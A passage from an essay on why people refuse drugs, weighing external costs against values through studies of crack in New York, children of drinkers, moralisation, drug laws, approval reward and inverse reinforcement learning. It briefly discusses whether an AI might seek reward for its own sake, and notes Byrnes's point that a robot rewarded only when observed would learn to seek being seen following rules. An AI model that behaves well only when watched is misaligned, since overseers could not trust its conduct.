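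The commenter suggested delicious food as a better test. It also triggers reward, but it is legal and widely eaten, and it attracts little disapproval. Another participant thought fast food was already a weak form of wireheading and that obesity showed that Turner was too optimistic.

Turner called this a good but weak point, and said it made him slightly more inclined to think that an AI system might care a lot about reward for its own sake. But he said that he didn't care much about delicious food, and that most people don't organise their lives around it. The commenter agreed and added that fullness limits how much anyone enjoys eating. People could get round this by vomiting and eating again, but few do so for the sake of another meal.

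Food is evidence that people readily take a pleasure when its immediate costs are low. But a slice of cake, like a glass of wine, threatens little that they care about, so the values explanation also predicts that they will eat it. Food therefore doesn't show that people would take cocaine if its immediate costs were as low.

Both explanations have more difficulty with someone who keeps overeating after a doctor warns them that it will kill them before their children grow up. They have both kinds of reason to stop, since an early death is a bodily cost and would also take them away from the people they love. They may believe the doctor completely, but they probably don't recoil from the sight of the food, as Maya might from the powder.

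## How aversion to drugs is learned from their costs

The overeater knows that the food is dangerous but doesn't dislike it, whereas Maya may recoil from cocaine before thinking about her own risk. According to the third position, she learned this reaction from the drug's costs, even though they fell on other people.

She could have learned this by watching those people, by coming to see drug use as wrong, by taking the law as a warning, or by imagining what others would think of her. The evidence is uneven. Most of the studies of illegal drugs are interviews, the randomised experiments are about contagious illness and sleeping aids, and the idea that people learn from imagined approval is still only a theory.

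### Watching what crack did to other people

Crack use spread quickly through New York between 1984 and 1986, levelled off by the end of the decade and then declined slowly. *Crack Distribution and Abuse in New York*, by Johnson, Dunlap and Tourigny, describes an ethnographic project that followed the trade from 1989 to 1997. Researchers spent long periods among the people they studied and interviewed 296 people in depth, most of whom sold or handled drugs. Inner-city youths born in the 1970s, who were children or teenagers when crack arrived, mostly avoided smoking it. They also avoided needles. Several AIDS research projects searched hard for young people who injected drugs and found virtually none among inner-city African-American youths.

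Over about a decade, crack prices held steady or fell, cocaine stayed as pure as it had been at the peak, and even occasional buyers had little trouble finding a seller. The cost explanation would lead us to expect the opposite, that crack had become more expensive or harder to find. These young people also had less to lose than Maya has. Many came from very troubled homes and had little chance of a steady legal job, so few can have refused crack to protect a career.

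But these youths had seen addiction, arrests, violence and deaths among older users up close, sometimes in their own families. They called people who ended up that way "crackheads", and Johnson and colleagues, citing work that Terry Furst and others published in 1999, report that no street youth wanted to be called one.

A hypothetical family shows how such an aversion could spread. A girl sees her uncle lose everything to crack and decides never to try it. She and her friends start using "crackhead" as an insult. Her younger brother barely remembers the uncle, but he learns the contempt along with the word, and eventually he is proud of not being a crackhead. By then he might refuse crack even if someone could prove to him that he wouldn't end up like his uncle. The New York research supports the first two stages, since the young people had seen the damage and despised the users. The pride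 is an inference, but people who despise crackheads probably take some pride in not being one.

The project can't show that young people avoided crack because they saw the damage it did. It had no comparison city where crack was just as available but young people never saw its effects, and Johnson and colleagues don't settle why they avoided it. Police enforcement and prison sentences increased in the same period. Johnson and colleagues doubt that policing had much effect on drug use, and some of these young people occasionally sold crack, despite severe penalties, while refusing to smoke it. Fear of the law can't easily explain why they would sell crack but not smoke it, although selling did bring in money. Smoking crack could also lose them work in the drug trade, because managers considered young users extremely unreliable.

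An aversion like this doesn't always last. For *Reorienting risk to resilience*, researchers asked street-involved youth what kept them from injecting drugs. Some named the stigma, and one said that for friends outside that life, seeing someone who injects was "almost like looking at a gremlin". Others had seen friends and relatives suffer. Most also named positive influences, such as supportive relationships and responsibility. Yet in *Social influences upon injection initiation among street-involved youth in Vancouver, Canada*, people who had gone on to inject remembered feeling much the same beforehand. One 22-year-old woman had thought injecting was disgusting, then came to see it as the cleanest and fastest way to take the drug. If both groups started with an aversion, something else must help explain why only some kept it. Both studies relied on people's explanations of their past choices,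 and those explanations may be wrong.

The damage people see can also be a poor guide to the risk. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining human recreational use of ‘pesticides’*, cite American figures for 2008 of about 1.9 million cocaine users and 5,100 cocaine-related lethal poisonings, a rate of 0.27% a year. At that rate, someone who knew 20 typical users would expect one to die of poisoning about every 18 years. Maya sees far more deaths because users come to her hospital when they overdose, not when they feel fine. If her 10% estimate in the earlier example came from the ward, it may well be too high. Leo's estimate may be too low, because his colleagues use cocaine and still turn up for rehearsal.

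### Children of heavy drinkers

Researchers can study this kind of learning more closely with alcohol, because they can follow parents and children for decades. Ernest Harburg and his colleagues did so in Tecumseh, Michigan, and described "aversive transmission," in which children drink less because a parent drank heavily.

Gleiberman, Harburg and colleagues (1991), in *Familial Transmission of Alcohol Use*, studied 190 sets of a father, a mother and an adult son or daughter. All three reported their drinking in 1960, and the sons and daughters did so again in 1977. Most children of high-volume drinkers drank less than their parents, and most children of non-drinkers drank, usually a little. The first result could reflect a learned aversion. But both groups of children were closer to the middle than their parents, which would happen even without any aversion, as long as children resemble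 their parents only weakly.

A recent Australian study found only a weak resemblance between parents' drinking and their adult children's. UNSW's *When do parents’ drinking habits influence children the most?* (2026) describes the study, in which the health economist Sergey Alexeev used 23 years of survey data on 6,650 young Australians and their parents. He found that when a parent drank 10% more, their adult child drank about 1% more. If that ratio held at all levels of drinking, someone whose parent drank four times the average would drink only about 15% more than average. They would drink much less than their parent without having been put off alcohol.

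To find an aversion, researchers have to measure something closer to it than the amount people drink. Haller and Chassin (2010), in *The Reciprocal Influences of Perceived Risk for Alcoholism and Alcohol Use*, did this with 804 participants in a long-running study of children of alcoholics. On three occasions they recorded how much people drank and how likely people thought they were to become alcoholics. They treated this perceived risk as a mediator, which is a variable through which a cause works. In the simplest version of such a model, the total effect of a parent's alcoholism is

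$$c = c' + ab$$

Here $a$ is how much the parent's alcoholism raises the child's perceived risk, $b$ is how much each extra point of perceived risk changes the child's drinking, and $c'$ is the effect of all other routes, such as genes, the parent's example and stress. Suppose that having an alcoholic parent raises perceived risk by 2 points and that each point reduces drinking by half a drink a week, so this route removes one drink a week. If the other routes add four, the child will drink three more a week than their peers. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the child had learned no caution, but without that caution the child would drink four more a week than their peers.

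Haller and Chassin found that parental alcoholism mostly went with heavier drinking, but people who thought they were at higher risk of alcoholism went on to drink less. The result held when other people reported on the participants' drinking, and when the researchers used parents' actual alcoholism instead of the children's impressions of it. Asking the same people repeatedly helps establish whether the belief or the drinking came first, but it doesn't rule out a confounder such as temperament. Cautious people may both worry more about alcoholism and drink less for other reasons.

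The effect is not consistent across families either. *Parental alcohol misuse and hazardous drinking among offspring*, a study of Norwegian teenagers, found that boys whose mothers misused alcohol were less likely than other boys to report drinking heavily. The researchers did not find this for girls, or for boys whose fathers misused alcohol, and they could not explain the difference. Because the result appeared in only one of the four pairings of parent and child, it could easily be due to chance.

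Most children who learn drinking habits from their parents learn to drink roughly as their parents do. In Alexeev's data, the resemblance was strongest when children were 15 to 17. It faded in their early twenties, then returned in their late twenties and thirties, when many were becoming parents. Genes can't explain all of the resemblance, because daughters drank like their mothers even when they were not biologically related.

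Watching adults use a drug can put children off it or encourage them to try it, depending on how visible the harm is. Children in New York saw crack ruin people, while most children in Australia see adults drink wine at dinner and go to work the next day. Cigarettes may attract new users partly because the worst harm takes decades to appear, so a smoker's child sees years of ordinary smoking before any illness.

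### When a dislike becomes a moral objection

Someone who avoids a drug because of what it did to an uncle may later come to think that using it is wrong. Rozin called this moralisation, and thought it happened to both individuals and whole cultures. His main example was smoking, which Americans once treated as a matter of taste and now often condemn. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, his 1997 paper with Markwith and Stoess, says that losing a relative to lung cancer or reading public-health statistics can have a powerful moralising effect. Cultures can also come to moralise something less, as Americans were doing with divorce and marijuana when the paper appeared.

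This would explain how a cost can turn into an objection that no longer depends on the cost. A woman whose father died of lung cancer might at first fear cigarettes and later come to think smoking is shameful. If someone then invented a safe cigarette, she would lose her original reason to avoid smoking but might keep the moral objection. In *The Process of Moralization*, Rozin added that an activity is more likely to become a moral matter if people associate it with a stigmatised group or if it harms children; both were true of crack.

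Rozin expected people to become disgusted by things they morally object to. He and his co-authors mention unpublished data suggesting that many Americans find cigarette smoking disgusting, but they tested the prediction on vegetarians. In 1987, they used notices on a university campus and in a natural-food shop to recruit people who avoided meat, and collected questionnaires from them. They compared 36 people who had first given up meat for moral or ecological reasons with 26 who had first done so for health.

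| Average score | Moral reasons first | Health reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust at meat | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Range of animal foods rejected (maximum 27) | 23.8 | 19.9 |
| Agreement with 20 reasons for avoiding meat (maximum 100) | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Liking for the taste, smell, texture and look of meat (maximum 36) | 13.4 | 15.5 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and fitted Rozin's predictions. For one of the disgust questions, people imagined a favourite soup containing a drop of meat broth too small to taste. People with stronger moral objections to meat liked the idea of this soup less, although the drop could not have affected their health either.

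The last row contradicted another of Rozin and colleagues' predictions, that moral vegetarians would dislike the taste and smell of meat more than health vegetarians did. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups disliked meat, since a neutral answer to all four questions would have given a score of 20. Apparently, people can come to dislike a food after giving it up for their health, without any moral conversion. In an earlier survey by Amato and Partridge, only 12% of the vegetarians said they had stopped eating meat because they disliked it, which also suggests that the dislike usually comes later.

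In the same survey, 48% of vegetarians said they had craved meat, and those with moral motives were as likely to have done so as those with health motives. If drugs work the same way, a former cocaine user could sincerely believe cocaine is wrong and still want it badly. Maya has never taken it, so she has no memory of pleasure to compete with her disgust.

None of this shows that moral objections cause disgust. Rozin and his co-authors questioned people once and relied on their memories of why they first gave up meat. People already disgusted by meat may have looked for moral reasons to avoid it. The researchers do not claim to have tested how moralisation happens.

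### Harm to other people

Experiments can test the first step directly by changing what people believe about a behaviour and then asking whether they think it is wrong. In *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, published by Psychology in Action, psychology doctoral student Sam Pratt describes five online studies that he and his colleagues ran with more than 2,000 American adults. In the first, people who believed that poor health harms others were also more likely to think that smoking, skipping a flu shot or gaining weight was immoral.

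In one experiment, participants read about someone who went to a public event while ill. The researchers used four versions of the story to separate harm from disgust.

| | No disgusting symptoms | Disgusting symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| **Not contagious** | Neither harmful nor disgusting | Disgusting only |
| **Highly contagious** | Harmful only | Harmful and disgusting |

People judged the behaviour most harshly when the illness was contagious, and disgusting symptoms alone were not enough to make them judge it so harshly. This fits the vegetarian study if disgust tends to follow a moral objection and does little to create one.

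Another experiment used sleeping aids such as melatonin, which few people had strong moral views about. Some participants read that sleeping aids cause traffic deaths by making drivers drowsy, and they became more likely to think using them was wrong. Others read that sleeping aids prevent traffic deaths by helping people sleep, and they became more likely to think using them was morally good.

Of the studies of learned aversion here, these two experiments come closest to showing causation, because the researchers decided what each group read. They show that information about harm changes a moral judgement made shortly afterwards. But they don't show that the judgement lasts or leads anyone to stop taking sleeping pills, and neither experiment was about an illegal drug.

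The participants also seem to have started with a value. Someone who condemns sleeping aids after reading about traffic deaths presumably already cared about road users and learned a new fact. The New York teenagers learned mainly what crack could do to them. Maya could have learned both lessons from a single patient, such as a young father who overdosed while looking after his children.

Harm to others doesn't obviously explain why people condemn victimless pleasures. Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard have proposed that people condemn them because they think indulgence weakens self-control and that people without self-control make unreliable partners. A man who gets high alone on Saturday has harmed nobody, but his neighbours may trust him less to repay a loan or keep a promise. If this is right, people's moral objections to a drug should depend on whether they think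 it makes users less reliable. Rhapsodol, the imaginary drug with no lasting effects, should then attract little disapproval unless people suspect that enjoying it every day would make someone lazy. The proposal would also explain why many people who condemn heroin don't object to coffee, although coffee drinkers can become dependent too.

### The law as evidence of danger

Maya probably heard as a child that cocaine was illegal. Children tend to assume that governments ban things for a reason, so she could think it was dangerous without a medical education. MacCoun counted a related effect among the ways the law influences drug use, in which a ban can mark a drug as off limits apart from the punishment.

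In *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults*, Kvillemo, Strandberg and Gripenberg (2022) found people reasoning this way in Sweden, where using cannabis is a crime. They interviewed 32 people aged 18 to 29 in the Stockholm region. Most named the ban as an important reason not to use cannabis, and some took it as a sign that the drug was unhealthy or dangerous. A 21-year-old man wondered why cannabis was illegal and guessed it was "probably because it is easy to get caught up in".

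An invented example shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose a teenager thinks cannabis is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly harmless. She believes that governments ban 90% of dangerous drugs and 30% of fairly harmless ones. Learning that cannabis is illegal makes her three times as confident that it is dangerous as that it is harmless, which is a probability of 75%. Then five of her friends try it and seem fine. If a user has a 60% chance of seeming fine when a drug is dangerous and a 90% chance when it is not, the odds that cannabis is dangerous become

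$$\frac{0.9}{0.3} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}\right)^5 \approx 0.4$$

This is a probability of about 28%, so her friends have more than cancelled the effect of the law. If she had believed that governments ban harmless drugs as readily as dangerous ones, the law would not have affected her estimate.

Something similar may have happened in Stockholm. About two-thirds of the people interviewed had tried cannabis, and some based their view of the risks on what they had seen. One man knew people who smoked cannabis every week and got top grades. Several distrusted official information because they thought it exaggerated the harm, and one blamed this on Sweden's zero-tolerance policy. But one woman refused cannabis partly because many of her friends had died from drug abuse.

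This suggests that the law should matter most for drugs that people rarely see anyone use. A Swedish student may know a dozen cannabis smokers but nobody who takes heroin, so she has little experience against which to check the message that heroin is dangerous. The law can also make alcohol seem safer, because a teenager who trusts the government may assume that anything on sale in a shop can't be very bad.

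The interviews show that some people reason this way, but not how many, or how much it changes what they do. Kvillemo and colleagues deliberately recruited both users and non-users, so the proportions in their sample can't be generalized to Swedes as a whole. People who mention the ban may be thinking of several things at once, including arrest, stigma and danger. Even the 21-year-old man began by saying that it was easy to get caught.

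### Approval from people who are not there

Contempt for crack users and respect for the law both depend on other people, but Maya might refuse cocaine even when she is alone. Psychologists call it internalisation when people come to follow a rule without the penalties that first made them follow it. Byrnes has proposed a mechanism for this, which he calls approval reward.

He thinks the human brain has an innate source of reward that responds to how other people feel about us. When Maya talks to her mother, her brain produces reward if her mother seems pleased with her and negative reward if her mother seems disgusted. The response is strongest when they are paying attention to each other, but it spreads to similar situations, including ones where Maya only imagines what her mother would think. The thought of taking cocaine in a locked bathroom can then immediately feel bad to Maya, even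 though her mother will never know.

On this account, refusing a drug isn't always a sacrifice. Byrnes thinks that saving up for a car, for example, often feels good straight away because the saver can imagine being admired for it, although people usually describe saving as accepting something unpleasant now for a benefit later. Going home sober could feel good to Maya for the same reason. In the earlier example it was worth only 5 units of pleasure, and approval reward would raise that figure.

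Byrnes contrasts this with reward that comes only from outside. If a trainer secretly rewarded a robot whenever it was seen following a rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to learn to want to be noticed following it. A child whose parents punish her only when they catch her might likewise learn to hide things well. Approval reward would teach her something different, because it depends on the reaction of an observer she imagines, and she can't hide from that observer. Byrnes thinks this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching, and why they shun people who break them.

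The theory doesn't predict that people will avoid drugs in general. Leo's friends use cocaine, and if he admires them, approval reward should make him more willing to join in. In the Swedish interviews, people often first tried cannabis because friends had some. The New York teenagers would have felt pressure from their friends not to use drugs. So approval reward could help explain how an aversion spreads and persists within a group, but the group must get the aversion from somewhere else, such as seeing older users.

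One reader objected that Byrnes's idea of approval reward was too loosely defined. If it can explain saving for a car, it can explain many things that might have other causes, and the reader couldn't see how its predictions differed from those of a rival theory. Treating shame as a cost raises the same problem. Byrnes does make some testable claims. He suggests that approval reward depends on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, though these cells are so far hypothetical. He also thinks approval reward is very weak in a certain type of sociopath. If so, imagined disapproval should influence these people less than it influences others, while price or arrest should influence them about as much. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because sociopaths may also be more impulsive.

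### An inherited defence against plant toxins

All these accounts assume that people have to learn their aversion to drugs, but the anthropologists Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan argue that some of it is inherited. Cocaine, nicotine, caffeine and THC (the main intoxicant in cannabis) are plant chemicals that evolved to interfere with the nervous systems of plant-eating animals. Animals have evolved defences against them, including bitter taste, nausea and enzymes that break down toxins. Nicotine triggers most of the known human defences, and a first cigarette can cause sweating, dizziness and an upset stomach.

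Hagen and colleagues propose that people have an evolved mechanism that regulates how much of a toxin they take in. They think the usual view among neuroscientists, that drugs "hijack" a reward system that evolved for food and sex, leaves too much unexplained. People eat tens or hundreds of grams of sugar, but they take drugs in milligrams, often in doses not far below a lethal one, and overdoses are still fairly rare. It would be surprising if a system for encouraging people to eat a lot happened to control such small amounts so precisely. The proposed mechanism would allow some drug use because plant toxins can be beneficial. For example, nicotine and THC are effective against parasitic worms, which have infected people throughout human evolution.

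The theory explains some patterns of drug use without reference to stigma or the law. Nicotine and many other plant toxins can damage a developing body, so children, and to a lesser extent women of childbearing age, should have evolved to avoid them. When laboratory animals can choose between a drug and another reward, such as sweetened water or company, most choose the other reward. This shows that an animal can pass up a drug without having learned about stigma or legal penalties. It doesn't show that the animals have an inherited aversion, since they may simply like sugar and company more.

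Hagen and colleagues do not exclude learning, and note that animals also choose plants by what has made them ill before and by what their mothers eat. Because the mechanism they propose regulates intake, it would lead many adults to use drugs moderately rather than abstain for life. Their evidence for it is indirect. They show that the body responds to nicotine as a poison and that some animals use plant toxins as medicine, but they do not show that an inherited mechanism keeps people away from cocaine.

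It would also be hard to explain Maya's refusal this way. Bitter taste and nausea can protect someone who already has a drug in their mouth, but Maya refuses while the powder is still on the table. She could have inherited a readiness to learn disgust for poisons, but she would still have to find out that cocaine is one.

It is even harder to explain differences between generations, or between forms of a drug, by an inherited aversion. Australians in their thirties are far more likely to have used cocaine than those aged 60 or over, and human biology doesn't change that quickly. Crack acts on the brain in the same way as powder cocaine, yet most Americans who have used cocaine have never tried crack. Crack may be more frightening because smoking delivers the drug faster, and it may also be harder to get in many places. But the teenagers in New York could get crack easily, and they had seen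 what it did to the people who smoked it.

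## Why the two explanations have no fixed shares

If the teenagers in New York came to despise crack because of what it did to other people, a defender of the cost explanation could count their refusals as evidence. The best reply from the values side is that a motive's origin does not settle how it works now. A girl may have learned to despise crack by seeing it ruin her uncle, but if she would still refuse crack that could not ruin her, danger is no longer her reason for refusing.

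### How a means becomes an end

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that people want it for what it buys. Yet some people come to want money for itself, and Mill thought that people could come to love virtue in the same way. An aversion to drugs could develop similarly, so that someone who first dislikes a crack pipe as a sign of harm may come to dislike the pipe itself.

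G. E. Moore, a later philosopher, thought Mill had contradicted himself. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore pointed out that Mill also claimed that people desire only pleasure, and money is not pleasure. The objection is a problem for Mill's theory, but it relies on his observation about money and so doesn't count against it. A similar question is whether Maya objects to cocaine itself or only to the unpleasant feeling she gets from thinking about it. If she only minds the feeling, she should be happy to take a pill that removes her disgust.

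In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned the idea into a general theory. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed, and that the remaining bond is "historical, not functional".

Allport's most striking example is a mother who never wanted her child. At first she looks after the baby because she fears the neighbours and the law, and perhaps hopes for support in her old age. With practice she comes to love the child. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer obliges her to help, but she sticks by him. If Allport is right about such mothers, even a parent's love, the values explanation's prime example of a reason to refuse drugs, can begin as a response to external costs.

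Allport described the mother as a familiar type and offered no data about her, but he also cited experiments. In one, Willard Olson put an irritating film on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month later the rats were still cleaning their ears far more than other rats, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. So a response to a cost can outlast the cost, though the experiment did not show whether the habit was permanent.

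Behaviourists could explain such habits without giving them any independent force. On their account, an angler might feel like fishing on a balmy June day only because he had fished in similar weather before. Allport replied that people with real interests also seek out some situations and ignore others. This suggests that if Maya only recoils when she sees the powder, she may have little more than a conditioned response. If she also leaves parties early and worries about what her daughter will see there, her aversion is shaping her plans.

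William McDougall, another psychologist, raised a harder objection. If habits turn into motives, he asked, why don't people who have perfected walking or dressing feel an ever stronger urge to walk or dress? Allport conceded the point and narrowed his claim: a skill drives people only while they are still mastering it, and love, art and science last as motives because nobody ever finishes them. That fits bringing up a child, but it fits refusing cocaine poorly, since there is little to master in saying no. It doesn't obviously fit phobias either, which Allport also counted as motives that had outlived their origins. He made a good case that motives can outlive their origins, but he didn't explain when to expect it.

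### How far a person has taken in a rule

In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*, psychologists Ryan and Deci (2000) distinguish four ways of following a rule that is not enjoyable in itself, based on how far the person has internalised it. The table applies them to a hypothetical case in which Maya's hospital tests its staff for drugs and then stops.

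| Form of regulation | Why Maya refuses cocaine | What she would probably do after the tests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| External | She might fail a test | Accept |
| Introjected | She would feel guilty, and she is proud of never having used drugs | Refuse, though a bad week might change her mind |
| Identified | She believes that staying sober matters | Refuse |
| Integrated | She believes it matters, and it fits the kind of nurse and mother she wants to be | Refuse |

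The last column follows Ryan and Deci's *Brick by Brick* (2019). They consider external regulation powerful but hard to sustain once the controls are removed, and introjected regulation fragile after setbacks. People who have reached identification or integration tend to persist without outside support. For example, researchers who followed elite swimmers found that those with more autonomous motives were more likely to keep going, though they may also have differed in other ways, such as having better coaches.

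Allport had cited an opposite finding, that factory workers who sped up to earn special incentives kept working at the faster pace after the incentives ended. Neither result can hold for every rule and every incentive. Ryan and Deci's scale allows for some of the variation, because two workers or two nurses can obey the same rule while having internalised it to different degrees. Ryan and Deci also say people need not pass through the four forms in order.

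How people learn a rule seems to affect which form it takes. Ryan and Deci describe a laboratory experiment, published in 1994, in which people had to do a dull task. Those who were given a meaningful reason for it, along with some freedom and sympathy, internalised the rule more fully. Those under pressure internalised it less, and mostly by introjection.

If the same is true of drugs, the threat of arrest should be less effective at teaching values than seeing an uncle ruined by drugs. The threat puts pressure on people, so it should mainly produce guilt. The uncle's ruin gives his niece a reason to avoid drugs that she can adopt as her own. This is only a guess, since the experiment had nothing to do with drugs, but if it is right, two equally large costs could leave people with quite different attitudes.

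### Three tests of a value

We can try three tests to decide whether an aversion has become a value. In the removal test, the cost ends and we see whether the person still refuses. In the belief test, the person becomes convinced that the cost has ended. In the endorsement test, the person learns where their aversion came from and decides whether to stand by it.

Allport's mother passes all three tests. The costs that first motivated her are gone, she knows it, and she probably wouldn't disown her love if she learned that it began with fear of the neighbours. Other people pass some tests and fail others. Suppose Maya and three other guests all refuse cocaine at the party.

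| Guest | Still refuses after the cost ends? | Still refuses once convinced it has ended? | Stands by the aversion after learning its origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya wants to be awake for her daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben fears fentanyl and has not heard that the local supply is now clean | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla has recoiled from white powder since she found her uncle dead | Yes | Yes | No |
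| Dev thinks using cocaine is wrong, but only the price has stopped him | No | No | Yes |

Ben passes the removal test only because he is badly informed. People respond to the costs they believe exist, so a reform can leave behaviour unchanged for years if nobody notices or trusts it. He also passes the endorsement test, because he is glad somebody warned him about fentanyl. But he endorses the fear as an accurate warning, and he will drop it when it stops being accurate. To find out whether someone holds a value, we would have to ask whether they would still endorse the aversion if its original reason no longer applied.

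Carla's refusal, by contrast, does not depend at all on any present danger, but she wishes she could get rid of it and would gladly take the pill that removes disgust. Allport mentions a real person in a similar position, the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced his intense phobia to a frightening encounter with a locomotive in early childhood. This explained why he had once been afraid, but not why he still was, and it did not cure him.

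Dev sincerely believes that using cocaine is wrong but takes it as soon as he can afford it. Either he has a value too weak to stop him or he has only an opinion. The removal test can't distinguish between these, because people often act against things they care about.

Dev may care about refusing drugs for its own sake but doesn't act on it. Carla would face no penalty for using drugs and still refuses, but she doesn't care about refusing for its own sake. Her aversion is neither a value nor an external cost. Counting every learned aversion as a value would overstate the values explanation, and counting them all as costs would be just as misleading.

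The tests are also flawed, because removal takes time to work and nobody can say how long an aversion must last to pass. Olson's rats would have passed after a month and might have failed after a year. An aversion to drugs may last longer than most, because someone who never goes near cocaine has few chances to find out that the danger is gone.

The endorsement test isn't independent of the costs either. A boy who grows up despising crack users will probably later approve of how he learned that contempt, partly because he still feels it. If he had grown up somewhere else, he might have found the same lesson cruel. So even when a person passes all three tests, costs that ended long ago may have produced both the aversion and the approval of it.

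### Costs that work through an aversion

Maya's values can therefore explain why she doesn't take cocaine tonight, even if external costs explain how she became someone who refuses it. Each single arrow in the diagram points from a cause to its effect.

$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
\text{past costs} & \longrightarrow & \text{aversion} \\
\updownarrow & & \downarrow \\
\text{present costs} & \longrightarrow & \text{avoidance}
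\end{array}
$$

People who saw the costs of a drug as children are more likely to have an aversion to it. Both the aversion and any present costs lead them to avoid the drug. Past and present costs usually go together, since a town that was hard on drug users twenty years ago probably still is.

In an example with invented numbers, the share of people who avoid a drug depends on whether they have an aversion to it and whether they currently face external costs.

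| | No present costs | Present costs |
|---|---|---|
| **No aversion** | 40% | 80% |
| **Aversion** | 90% | 95% |

Suppose that 80% of people who grew up seeing the drug's costs have an aversion to it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among people who grew up seeing costs and still face them, the share who avoid the drug is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 92\%$$

The same calculation gives the share for each of the other histories.

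| | No present costs | Present costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Grew up without seeing costs** | 50% | 83% |
| **Grew up seeing costs** | 80% | 92% |

Half of the people would avoid the drug even if it had never had any costs. Some of them are not interested, some have other values that conflict with it, and some have developed an aversion in another way. Past and present costs together raise avoidance from 50% to 92%, and the difficulty is in dividing those 42 points between the two explanations.

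If we first count the aversion people learned by growing up seeing costs, it raises avoidance from 50% to 80% and gets 30 points, which leaves 12 for present costs. If we count present costs first, they raise avoidance from 50% to 83% and get 33 points, which leaves 9 for the aversion. So for the same people, the aversion explains 71% of the rise if we count it first and 21% if we count it second.

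Averaging the two counts would give the aversion 19.5 points and present costs 22.5, but these averages don't show what would happen if either cause disappeared.

The order matters because the two causes overlap. Of every 1,000 people who grew up seeing costs and still face them, 800 have an aversion, and 760 of those avoid the drug. If the present costs ended, 720 of them would still avoid it. The costs make no difference to those 720 people while their aversion lasts, but if they had no aversion, the same costs would stop many of them from using the drug.

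The shares would be unclear even without overlap. Suppose that an aversion always added 30 points to avoidance and present costs always added 20. Past costs make an aversion 60 percentage points more common, so they would add 18 points and present costs would add 20, whichever we counted first. But we could still credit the 18 points to either explanation. We could credit them to values if the aversion has become a value, because it causes the avoidance today, or to external costs, because these people would not have the aversion without past costs.

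### Why comparing people can mislead

The same structure can mislead a researcher who surveys people once. Suppose half of a country's people live in towns where the drug has always carried heavy costs, and half in towns where it never has. Under the original figures, 94% of people with an aversion avoid the drug, compared with 48% of people without one, so the aversion appears to raise avoidance by 46 percentage points.

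Some of that gap is due to present costs. Most people with an aversion live in the costly towns, where the drug would be unattractive anyway. Costs are therefore a confounder, and the researcher should compare people in the same kind of town. In that comparison, the aversion accounts for 15 points in the costly towns and 50 in the others, an average of 32.5.

A similar adjustment, comparing people who have the same attitude to the drug, would understate the total effect of costs. Present costs make a difference of 40 points among people without an aversion and 5 among people with one, an average of 22.5, while the full difference between the two kinds of town is 42. The adjustment misses the rest because the aversion is a mediator. Past costs have part of their effect by producing it, and holding it fixed removes that part.

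Studies can also disagree because they measure at different times. If a reform ended the present costs tomorrow, avoidance would at first fall only from 92% to 80%, because adults would keep the aversion they had already learned. It would reach 65% when people who had never seen the costs made up half the population, and 50% when they made up all of it. A study done in the first year would correctly find that costs explained little of the avoidance in that period, and one done two generations later would correctly find that they explained a great deal.

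Introducing costs would have a larger immediate effect than removing them. In a country where the drug had never carried costs, introducing them would raise avoidance at once by 33 points, from 50% to 83%, and then to 92% as children grew up seeing them. Dropping the same costs would have an immediate effect of only 12 points. So we might not learn much from a new ban about what would happen if a country lifted an old one.

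In real populations, adults may lose their aversion when their friends start using the drug or when they see that users come to no harm. The diagram also leaves out an arrow from aversion back to costs. People who despise drug users shun them and may vote for harsher laws, so one person's aversion adds to the costs another person faces. If a law were repealed, stigma would therefore remain at first, then weaken as fewer people learned the aversion.

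### What choices alone can reveal

We might try to avoid these problems by inferring what people want from what they choose. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. They represent an agent's goals as a "reward function", which here means whatever the agent is trying to get, not the signal that trains it.

The main difficulty is that many different goals can fit the same behaviour. This has been clear since Ng and Russell's early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which described all the reward functions that would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal and named this degeneracy as a key problem. Even a complete lack of goals fits, because if Maya doesn't care about anything, refusing cocaine is as good as any other choice.

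The problem is worse if we don't know how well people pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The behaviour we see is

$$\pi = p(R)$$

We observe only Maya's behavior $\pi$, and for any reward function $R$, there is some planner that would produce $\pi$ from it. Her refusals are equally consistent with wanting to refuse and acting sensibly, and with longing for cocaine but always doing the opposite of what would get it.

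Simplicity may not rule out the second woman. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. They argue that reversing both hardly lengthens the program, while a realistic account of human goals and biases is more complex than some absurd ones. Their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, which nobody has precisely defined. Watching Maya in more situations won't help either, because a woman who wants the opposite and acts against what she wants behaves the same as the sensible one in every situation.

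Nobody would seriously believe this about Maya, because we already assume things about people that we can't learn from her refusals. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest that people share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

People may disagree about whether a learned aversion is a value or an external cost. We could say that Carla's goals include avoiding white powder and that she pursues them well, or that she would like to try cocaine but a phobia stops her. Her refusals fit both descriptions. The endorsement test supports the second, but only if we assume that what people approve of on reflection is a better guide to their goals than what they do.

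*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a more hopeful result by assuming that the researcher knows how the agent chooses. The agent usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one, and the researcher knows how much randomness to expect. Even then, the researcher cannot work out the agent's goals from its choices in one environment, because every guess about how much the agent values each future situation gives a different reward function that fits the behaviour exactly.

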